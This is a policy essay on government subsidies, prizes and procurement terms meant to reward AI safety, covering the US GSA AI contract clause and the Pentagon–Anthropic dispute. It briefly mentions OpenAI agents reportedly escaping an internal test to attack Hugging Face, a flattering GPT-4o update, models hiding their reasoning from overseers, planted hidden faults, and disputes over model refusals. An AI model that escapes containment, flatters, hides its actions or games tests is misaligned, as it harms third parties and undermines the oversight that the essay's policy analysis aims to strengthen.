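Governments already subsidize computing power for AI companies, usually for reasons other than safety. Beijing provides 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million), and Shenzhen 500 million yuan, covering up to half of a company's computing costs, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*).

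Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out when cheaper computing power makes AI safer. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α/p^θ.

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power the developer uses for performance and safety. β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve with more computing power, and B and A measure how productive the developer is. Safety *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 10% risk.

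The parameter θ measures how strongly safety trades off against performance. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is zero, there is no trade-off, and θ can be negative where better systems are easier to make safe. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

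When computing power gets cheaper, developers buy more for both purposes. If identical developers double both amounts, each multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both 0.5 and a starting risk of 10%, the risk rises to about 13.6% if θ is 2, and falls to about 8.5% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power makes identical developers less safe whenever θ is greater than α/β, even if they also change how they divide their computing power.

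### Which developer to help

A subsidy that helps a lagging developer catch up can encourage every developer to move computing power from safety to performance. This is because the closer two developers are, the more each gains from a small improvement in performance. If they are level, 1% more performance raises a developer's chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion when the prize is $2 trillion. If one has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%, the same improvement is worth $3.2 billion to either.

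Jensen and colleagues find that when the trade-off is strong, it is safer to subsidize the leader, who can then worry less about its rival. When the trade-off is even stronger, a moderate subsidy to any developer does harm, and the best policy is to give none. The advice can reverse when the trade-off is weak and any developer can cause a disaster. In that case, both developers would invest in safety anyway, but subsidizing the leader pushes the weaker one to cut back on safety to keep up.

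A very large subsidy to one developer always works in this model, because it puts that developer so far ahead that it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. If a better AI were worth more even without a rival, the subsidized developer would still have a reason to neglect safety for performance.

Subsidizing the more careful developer can fail too. When two developers differ only in how much they think they would lose in a disaster, subsidizing the more careful one makes its rival cut corners, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for this. Subsidizing the less careful developer instead reduces the pressure it feels to compete, and its careful rival won't cut corners by much. In one of the paper's examples, one developer expects to lose twice as much in a disaster as the other does, and subsidizing the less careful developer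 is safer at every strength of trade-off tested. In another example, where safety is easier to achieve and performance harder, subsidizing the careful developer is better if the trade-off is strong.

A developer can also be careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. The subsidy should go to that developer if its rival thinks safety is much easier and only the winner can cause a disaster. This rule does not hold if their views differ only a little, or if any developer can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them, and nobody seems to have measured θ for real frontier models.

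Later work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also finds that cheap computing power can help or harm, but in their model the result depends on how many firms are racing. According to UChicago Harris, they also find that a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed could encourage private developers to be more cautious. The warning about subsidizing careful developers can still hold, because the careful developer in Jensen and colleagues' model, unlike the public project, still wants to win and uses part of its subsidy to compete. A government should therefore pay for a commitment to go slower, not just for a good attitude to risk.

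Reserving the subsidy for safety work may achieve little. If a developer already uses $600 million of computing power for safety and the government gives it another $500 million for safety, the developer can move $500 million of its own to capability research. The government would also have to require the developer to maintain its own safety spending. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets a discount on computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety.

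### Prizes for a defined result

A government pays a prize only for success, so it doesn't have to decide in advance which team or approach is best. Suppose a firm could spend $10 billion on an attempt to find a safety method, with a one-in-four chance of success. The firm would gain $8 billion from a working method, so it needs a prize of at least $32 billion to try. The government's expected payment for a $32 billion prize is a quarter of that, or $8 billion. If rivals can copy the method, the expected benefit to society is $50 billion.

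An outside laboratory with no AI business of its own would need a $40 billion prize, and would have to raise the first $10 billion itself. Grants are therefore better for universities and small teams, which can't afford to lose the money. Prizes can also attract several teams to the same problem, which raises the chance of success but makes each team less likely to be paid.

A prize works best when the organizers can check the result. In a contest that ended in 2025, the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA offered prizes for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and fixed 43 of them, and the winning team received $4 million. Success is harder to define in alignment research. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, paid $274,000 for ideas on how to make an AI model reveal the information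 it holds, but nobody solved the problem.

A government could plant hidden faults in AI models and offer a prize for methods that find them. A winning method might still miss faults that arise naturally, so it would be sensible to hold back half the prize until developers have used it to find real faults.

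## Designing public purchases that reward safety

Governments buy AI systems for their own use, and how they choose among sellers can change what developers build. A government can pay extra for a safety feature that other customers won't pay for, such as a complete log of an agent's actions that the agent can't alter. It can require safety work as a condition of a lucrative contract. Or it can adopt a standard that private buyers such as banks and insurers copy, so that developers have to meet it to sell to them as well.

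Paying the hypothetical firm directly for its safety work costs just over $2 billion, the same as a subsidy. Attaching a safety condition to a purchase the government already planned can cost much less, because the firm does the work to earn the profit on the contract. The government may still pay a higher price if the condition reduces the number of bidders.

### How large the contract has to be

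The firm loses $2 billion by doing the safety work, so the contract has to bring it more than $2 billion in profit. At a 10% profit margin, the contract must be worth more than $20 billion. In the race version, where the firm is $102 billion short, it must be worth more than $1 trillion.

Governments appear to spend far less than this on frontier models, although nobody seems to publish a total. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At a 10% margin, each contract would earn a developer at most $20 million, so the firm would need more than a hundred such contracts. Public spending has probably grown since then, but so have private sales. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $20 billion contract spread over a year would equal roughly 30% of Anthropic's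 sales at that quarter's rate, which is certainly large enough to get a developer's attention.

A trillion-dollar contract is out of the question. It would exceed the annual US military budget, which Moreira Tomei and colleagues put at $916 billion. It would also equal about a third of what public bodies in the European Union bought in 2025, which was €2.5 trillion ($2.91 trillion) according to Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, ‘Buy European’ criteria* (2026).

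The result depends heavily on the margin. Selling more of an existing model adds nothing to research costs, and Anthropic's recent margin before those costs was an estimated 66%. At that margin, a contract of just over $3 billion would cover the smaller shortfall, and one of about $155 billion would cover the larger. Government work usually costs more to deliver, because it needs separate secure computers and a lot of paperwork, so the true margin is probably between 10% and 66%. A developer short of computing power would also have to give up private sales to serve the government, and then only the difference in profit between the contract and those sales would count.

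Competition for a single contract weakens the incentive to do safety work. If two equally good developers must both finish the work before the government picks one, each has a 50% chance of the profit, so the contract has to be worth more than $40 billion to justify that work. The government could instead let the winner do the safety work after the award. Or it could buy from every developer that qualifies, though each would then need $20 billion of business.

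As with subsidies, public purchasing would cost far less if all four developers in the race took part, since four contracts of just over $20 billion would then be enough. But a developer can decline to bid, skip the safety work and get ahead, and a public buyer can't easily cancel one company's contract because a rival did so.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also doubt that even strong purchasing rules would deal fully with the risks of frontier AI, partly because some developers don't sell to governments. They see such rules as a middle ground between industry-wide requirements and doing nothing, and as a way to learn what works.

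### Requirements and points

"The system must be safe" is useless as a contract term because nobody can test it. Buyers can instead describe what a product must do and leave the method to the supplier, which lawyers call functional procurement. EU law allows this and, as Edquist and Quinot (2025) point out, even calls for it "as widely as possible". For example, a government could require that an AI agent take unauthorized actions in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. To be 95% confident that the agent meets this limit, the government would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for software.

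Trials like these don't show what a model would do in untested situations. The contract should therefore also cover the developer's conduct, including how it protects the model from theft, who can stop a release, and how it supervises the models it uses internally. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. Requirements limited to the product the government receives would not cover internal use.

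The government then has to decide whether to make safety a minimum requirement or award points for it when comparing bids. Suppose price counts for 70 points and quality for 30, of which safety gets 10. The cheapest bid gets all 70 price points, and a bid that costs 10% more gets 70/1.1, or 63.6. If the more expensive system scores 10 for safety, the cheaper one scores 4, and they are otherwise equal, the cheaper one wins by 0.4 points. If safety counted for 15 points and the systems scored 15 and 6, the safer one would win by 2.6.

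In September 2026 the European Commission proposed that quality should count for at least 30% of the score in most public contracts, according to Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regulation Replaces 2014 Directives* (2026). Buyers could use a lower share if they justified it. "Quality" in the proposal includes innovation, security and environmental benefits, so a buyer could comply without giving any points for AI safety.

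If a public buyer sets a minimum safety standard, a developer can't make up for a dangerous fault by offering a low price. But the developer gains nothing by exceeding the minimum, and one that would have done more may stop there. Simcoe and Toffel (2014) warn in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* that a sharp cutoff in a green purchasing rule could reduce the supply of green goods in this way. I would set a minimum standard for preventing misuse and loss of control, where the worst harm falls on third parties, and award points for exceeding it.

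Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest two existing models for such requirements. The US Defense Department's cybersecurity certification has three levels, with stricter requirements for suppliers that handle more sensitive information. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a company sell a new medical device more quickly if it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Similarly, an AI developer that met set risk benchmarks could get easier access to public contracts, and would have to report problems afterwards.

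The levels would suit AI quite well, because a model that drafts letters needs less scrutiny than one that runs a power station. Equivalence is more doubtful, because a model that can do something no earlier model could do has no equivalent, and each model in a series could pass as equivalent to the last while being slightly riskier. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also warn that the cost of compliance can keep smaller companies out, which would leave the government with fewer suppliers.

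### Audits, updates and breaches

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require an outside audit before they buy frontier AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defense. The contract would specify how thorough the audit must be, which risks it covers and which auditors qualify. They also want governments to require insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks, though they expect it to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI systems. Several co-authors work for organizations that test or insure such systems and could gain from these rules, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

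One auditing proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The proposal recommends the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out the top two levels. A contract that demanded them now would exclude every bidder or, more likely, encourage auditors to cut corners.

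To make cheating harder, Brundage and colleagues propose that developers promise not to keep test questions or train on them. Auditors could also hide marked data in the tests to help them check whether a developer had broken this promise. As with risk assessments for a tax, the government should choose the auditor, and it could add the cost of the audit to the contract.

Developers change their models so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025 lasted only days, so an annual audit would probably have missed it. Brundage and colleagues think each audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse automatically when those conditions change. A contract could apply this as follows:

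1. The developer tells the government about any significant change before making it.
2. Government users stay on the old version until the new one passes the tests that the change affects.
3. Urgent security repairs go in at once, and testing follows within a fixed time.
4. A serious incident anywhere, including in the developer's internal use, leads to a new review.

A contract also needs a penalty for breach, because cancellation is a weak threat when the developer knows a hospital can't work without the system. Suppose the invented firm wins a $25 billion contract at a 10% margin. It ends up $0.5 billion better off than without the contract if it does the safety work, and $2.5 billion better off if it only pretends to and isn't caught. If the only penalty is losing the $2.5 billion profit, doing the work is more profitable on average only when the chance of being caught is above 80%.

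If the government instead withholds $8 billion of the price until the contract ends, and keeps the money if it finds a breach, a 25% chance of being caught is enough to deter one. The firm also can't avoid this penalty by going bankrupt, because the government already has the money. A smaller developer might not be able to wait that long for its payment, so the amount withheld has to suit the supplier.

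### Buying research under EU law

The contracts described so far are for safer systems that somebody already knows how to build. If nobody knows how, a government can buy the research. EU law offers two main ways to do this, which differ in whether the government also arranges to buy the finished product.

In pre-commercial procurement, the government buys only research and development. Several suppliers compete through successive phases and share the risks and benefits with the buyer. A group of health services might pay four teams to design a monitor for medical AI agents, choose two to build prototypes and then test both. Buying the finished monitor would require a separate contract. Suppliers often keep the right to sell the results, so a government that wants every developer to use a safety method should require publication or a free license, and expect to pay more for it.

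An innovation partnership covers both the research and the purchase. The government buys the finished product if it meets the performance level and maximum cost that the two sides agreed. This gives a developer more reason to take part, since it knows it will have a customer if it meets those terms. But EU public bodies awarded only 199 contracts this way from 2016 to 2023, according to European Law Blog's *The EU Innovation Act and R&D procurement*. Edquist and Quinot blame this partly on the law, which they say is too vague to be useful.

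The Commission's September 2026 proposals would replace the innovation partnership with a new procedure. A buyer would start from a social problem instead of a product specification and test the proposed solutions. It could then award a contract for the successful one up to five years after its decision. Five years is a long time in AI, so the buyer would need to repeat the safety tests before signing. A companion law would cover contracts for research alone. Negotiators aim to finish the purchasing law by the end of 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*.

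European Law Blog reports that research makes up 0.6% of public purchasing in the EU, compared with 3.5% in the United States. The EU share is about €15 billion a year across all fields of research, and would be about €75 billion if it rose to 3%, a figure the Commission has considered. Research contracts can pay for safety work directly, so a few billion euros of them would do as much for the hypothetical firm as $20 billion of ordinary purchases.

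### Promising to buy before the product exists

An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a stated standard. Its main purpose is to solve what economists call a hold-up problem. Once a company has spent money on research and factories, a buyer can offer to pay little more than the cost of production, and the company may have to accept. A company that expects this won't invest enough. Similarly, an AI developer might fear that after it had spent $10 billion on a safer model, governments would refuse to pay extra for it.

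The best-known example concerns vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. According to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Companies could compete for ten-year contracts to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that promised 30 million doses a year (15% of the expected need) got 15% of the fund as an extra payment on its first sales. GSK and Pfizer each promised that amount in 2010.

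By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it has saved 700,000 lives, but some countries would have bought it anyway. To estimate the commitment's effect, they compared the vaccine with one against rotavirus, which the same countries introduced at about the same time without a commitment. Coverage in these countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for pneumococcus than for rotavirus. At the rotavirus vaccine's rate, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

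This is encouraging, but it compares only two vaccines, and many other things could have made one spread faster. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, say they have no valid way to tell what would have happened without it. There is also little evidence that the commitment led to new inventions. One pneumococcus vaccine was already on sale in rich countries and others were in late trials, so the commitment mainly gave companies a reason to build more factories. For AI, the closest parallel is a safety measure that developers already know how to carry out but don't use widely, such as very strong protection against model theft.

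Governments can commit to much larger purchases when they are frightened enough. The United States began ordering Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, before regulators had approved any, and its orders eventually came to $29.2 billion, more than the $20 billion the hypothetical firm needs. But voters badly wanted those vaccines, and decades of publicly funded research had made them possible.

The donors behind the pneumococcus commitment tied their money to the amount each company promised to supply. They did this because, as Kremer and colleagues explain, a company with no competitors could have responded to a simple per-dose subsidy by building a small factory and collecting the whole fund slowly. A government that paid for each use of a safe AI model would have a similar problem, because a developer could make one safe model for public customers and develop the rest as before. Payment should instead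 depend on how many of the developer's models, including internal ones, meet the standard.

They also argue that offering too much is better than offering too little. They calculate that a price of $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that companies would refuse to take part, though this depends on what else donors would have done with the savings. In the invented example, the safety work has a net benefit to society of $40 billion, so adding $1 billion to the offer is worthwhile if it makes the firm at least 2.5 percentage points more likely to accept, even if we count the whole payment as a loss.

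### Whether private buyers follow

Since governments buy so little frontier AI, they would have much more influence if private buyers adopted their standards. Simcoe and Toffel studied whether this happened with green buildings. From 2001 to 2008, some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, usually LEED, but did not require it of private builders. Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 of these cities with 180 others that had similar populations and shares of Toyota Prius cars, which they used as a sign of green tastes.

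Private builders registered 2.1 more projects for LEED certification for each year that a city had such a rule, compared with an average total of 7.4 over the whole period. Registrations also rose in neighboring cities without a rule, by about 12% of their average. When Simcoe and Toffel looked at changes within each city over time, the effect was still clear in the neighboring cities, but in the cities with the rule it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence therefore supports some copying by private builders, but how much is uncertain.

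Simcoe and Toffel think the rules worked mainly by solving a coordination problem. Architects and contractors didn't want to train in LEED until there was demand for it, and builders didn't want to use LEED until they could hire trained people. The cities' own projects gave both groups a reason to start. Consistent with this, cities with a rule gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than similar cities without one.

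AI auditing may have the same problem. Few companies can audit a frontier developer thoroughly, partly because few customers ask for such audits, and customers can't ask for a service that hardly anyone sells. Public contracts that required audits would give auditors a reason to hire and train people, and banks could then use the same auditors. I think this is the most useful lesson from the green buildings, and Brundage and colleagues also expect public purchasing to help the audit market grow.

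Other conditions were more favorable for green buildings. Governments accounted for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair. Private owners also gained from copying the cities, because they could charge 3% to 5% more rent for certified buildings. A bank also gains from a more reliable AI system, but it gains little from a model that is harder to use to attack somebody else. Private buyers will probably copy the parts of a public standard that protect them and ignore the rest, unless a single certificate covers everything.

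If such a certificate existed, a few buyers could strongly influence AI developers. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite Walmart and Apple as companies whose purchasing rules change how their suppliers behave. Five customers account for roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, or about $17 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. If those five demanded the certificate, the effect on Anthropic would be nearly as large as that of a $20 billion public contract.

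Simcoe and Toffel didn't measure whether the extra certified buildings used less energy. Builders could earn LEED points by cleaning up polluted land, but also by installing bike racks. AI developers would also look for easy ways to earn credit, such as publishing a safety policy that nobody follows.

### When the standard keeps changing

The pneumococcus donors could sign ten-year contracts because doctors broadly agreed on what a working vaccine was and were likely to keep agreeing. People disagree about what a safe AI system is, and a test that is difficult this year may be useless next year. Simcoe and Toffel warn that public purchasing can lock a market into the standard a government happens to choose, especially if companies designed that standard to avoid stricter rules. Developers would lobby for a definition of safety that their current models already meet.

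A government could write the goal into the contract and let an independent body update the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend this combination of lasting goals and changing methods for audits in general. But updating the tests partly brings back the hold-up problem, because a developer may fear that the body will tighten them after the developer has spent its money. With a $25 billion contract at a 10% margin, the invented firm does the safety work only if it thinks its chance of being paid is above 80%. If it puts the chance at 50%, the contract has to be worth more than $40 billion.

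Paying in stages would reduce this fear. The developer could earn part of the money by passing the tests in force when it signed, and the rest by passing later versions. Contracts of a year or two, renewable for systems that still pass, would also limit how long a government is stuck with a bad standard, but they would give developers less reason to make large investments.

The best design also depends on how close the product is to being ready, as Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) found for vaccines in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. For a distant product, the specification might turn out to describe something nobody wants. To avoid wasting public money on such a product, their earlier paper recommends making the users pay part of the price. For AI, hospitals and government departments could each pay a share from their own budgets. This works for safety that the users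 care about, but a hospital's willingness to pay is a poor guide to the danger to outsiders, which assessors would still have to judge.

Kremer and colleagues also suggest launching several commitments together, some for products that are nearly ready and some for distant ones, because politicians want results while they are still in office. Governments could promise to buy AI services from developers that protect their models well against theft, which inspectors can already check. They could make a separate promise to buy a reliable method for detecting deceptive models, which would cost very little unless someone developed one.

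## What governments now demand when they buy AI

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the US federal government. On September 28, 2026, it issued a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The clause took effect on October 19. Most of it protects the government's data, some of it helps an agency keep control of the system it has bought, and very little protects anyone outside the contract.

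### The terms of the American clause

The clause covers products that have a language model as a material feature and that receive or produce government data, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. These include chatbots, software agents and office tools with AI built in. The clause generally doesn't apply when a contractor uses AI only for its own back-office work, and it doesn't cover the models a developer runs internally to build its next model.

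GSA introduced the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations before going through formal rulemaking. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations, and officials may add it to existing contracts. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it is effectively policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation.

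Under the data terms, the government owns what it puts into the system, what comes out, and anything the contractor builds specially for the government. The contractor can't train models on this data unless the contract expressly allows it, must keep it separate from other customers' data, and must normally delete it when the contract ends. A bank would ask for much the same, so these terms mostly reward safety that customers already want. They also help the people whose tax and medical records the government holds.

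The contractor must give agencies "commercially reasonable means" to oversee the model, intervene, and trace what it did. When a model reasons in steps, looks things up or acts as an agent, the agency must be able to see a summary of its recorded steps. An official could then notice that an agent had opened files nobody asked it to open. But the clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, so it would do little to expose a model that hid what it was doing.

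The contractor also has to report certain events:

- a security incident that may affect government data, within 72 hours of discovering it, with daily updates until it is resolved;
- a material violation of the clause, within 72 hours of actually learning of it;
- a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the answers worse, within seven days.

The first deadline would probably not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and the victim was another company. Both 72-hour periods also start only when the contractor finds out, so a developer that monitors its systems badly gets more time. This rewards poor monitoring unless the government also checks the monitoring.

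The seven-day notice does more for third parties, because guardrails stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. But as FedScoop describes it, the notice can come after the change. A short-lived change, like the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, could be reversed before the notice was due.

The government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it can suspend use of the model at any time. These powers could be a strong incentive. But "safety" here could mean a model refuses to help design a weapon, or just that it gives correct answers about pensions. An agency will naturally test first for whatever affects its own work.

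An unlimited right to suspend may also discourage investment, as a changing standard can, because a developer can't be sure of being paid for its safety work. The developer would have more reason to do that work if the government could suspend only after a failed test.

### How the clause changed

GSA published its first draft in March 2026, soon after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for all lawful purposes.

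That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the seller's "discretionary policies". The seller would not have had to retrain the model, so the seller could presumably have kept refusals learned in training, but might have had to remove a filter added afterwards.

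A ban on refusals responds to a real complaint. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records that Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Anthropic could adjust the model for one agency with a good reason, but the March draft would have overridden refusal policies for every agency, whatever its reason.

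The March draft also contained two "unbiased AI principles". One required truthful answers, and the other required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that didn't favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". If the government ended a contract because the seller had broken these principles, the seller had to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system. The draft set no such charge for a seller whose model proved easy to misuse.

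Much of this came from the White House. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued two memoranda. One, M-25-22, told agencies to put certain terms into AI contracts, and GSA issued the draft under it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The other, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about people's benefits, agencies must test the system first, assess its effects and provide human oversight. The unbiased AI principles come from a July 2025 executive order, and OMB told agencies how to apply them in a third memorandum, M-26-04, that December.

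M-25-21 probably does more to protect third parties than anything in the GSA clause. But it requires the agency, not the developer, to protect people from the government's own use of AI. A developer has to supply information for the assessment but can pass it without addressing criminal misuse of the same model.

GSA published its second draft in June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft narrowed the "any lawful Government purpose" license and promised sellers written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but called some duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. FedScoop and MeriTalk describe the final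 clause at length without mentioning a ban on refusals, so GSA probably dropped the ban too.

The final version mostly drops the unbiased AI principles. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to train and configure a model to be accurate and objective and to indicate uncertainty. If an order is terminated for cause, the seller pays for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

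| Term | March draft | Final clause | Kind of safety affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals under the seller's policies | Broad license dropped in June | Protection of third parties |
| Truth and neutrality | Unbiased AI principles | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective | Reliability |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for American systems, and disclosure of foreign governments' influence | Mainly data security |
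| Record of the model's steps | Summary, with reasons for choosing a model and links to sources | Summary of recorded steps | Control |
| Weaker guardrails | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days | Protection of third parties |
| Suspension | Until performance problems are resolved | At any time | Depends on the reason |

A late change narrowed which suppliers the duties cover, which could matter more for safety than it seems to. The June draft covered the entire supply chain, including developers with no government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). In the final version, the duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this, saying that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

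That is sensible for a rule about data. But when a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never touches the government's data. The clause therefore seems to impose no obligation on the company best placed to make the model safer. The contractor must still use its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, but under the new definition the developer may not be one.

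The published terms do not offer a higher price for a safer model. The clause sets minimum requirements. To reward safety beyond those, agencies would have to award points for it separately when they compare bids.

### What the Defense Department bought in 2025

The Defense Department's four 2025 agreements with AI developers were each capped at $200 million, so the developers could earn far less. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to fit AI into work across the department.

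The department announced xAI's award days after Grok's antisemitic posts, so a very public failure of the model's guardrails didn't delay the announcement. Officials may still have thought the posts unacceptable, since the department must have prepared the award well before they appeared. All four developers got the same ceiling, so none could earn a larger award by having a better safety record.

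### The dispute over Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Their terms of use were looser than the commercial ones, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. In the fall of 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

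On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without its usage restrictions.

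Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

The department argues that an elected government should decide how a country fights, because it answers to voters and courts for its military operations and Anthropic doesn't. Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. An army also has to know that its equipment will work. If a supplier can build refusals into a model, a commander may discover one in the middle of an operation.

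Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and said it had learned where the model failed by training and testing it. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. The restrictions existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude.

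Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Lin also thought that if officials really feared sabotage, it was odd for them to keep negotiating with Anthropic and to threaten to declare it essential.

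On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority also found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

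For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from buying it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

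### When the public buyer dislikes a safety restriction

Both restrictions protect third parties to some extent. Mass surveillance harms people who have no part in the contract. An autonomous weapon that fails may kill the department's own soldiers, whom the department cares about, but it may also kill civilians. The weapons restriction is also partly about control, since it keeps a person in charge of the decision to kill.

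Here the government was the customer, and it wanted fewer restrictions than the seller did. The argument for public purchasing assumes that a public buyer will give more weight to harm to outsiders than a private buyer would. That may be true of a health ministry buying a diagnostic tool, but it is less likely when a restriction limits what the buyer itself can do. Even a department that bought only the safety features it wanted could still improve reliability and data security.

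One can accept much of the department's case and still object to the penalty, because a buyer that doesn't like a product can buy another. Lin (2026) made clear in March that her order didn't require the department to use Claude, and by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If the department had only changed supplier, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the agreement's maximum value. However, the claim of billions is the company's own, made during a lawsuit, and its total revenue still grew rapidly in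 2026.

A threat of this kind can cancel out other measures meant to reward safety. Suppose the invented firm's safety work includes a restriction that a defense department dislikes, and the department's ban would cost the firm $3 billion in profit. The work was already $2 billion short of being worthwhile for the firm, so the gap is now $5 billion. To close it with a contract at a 10% margin, a civilian agency would need to spend more than $50 billion instead of $20 billion. Most of the contract's profit would offset the loss caused by another part of the same government.

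The threat may also affect other developers. Any company that sells to the department can see what happened to Anthropic, and quietly dropping a restriction is easier than spending a year in court. But Anthropic kept both of its restrictions, so even a large penalty doesn't always work.

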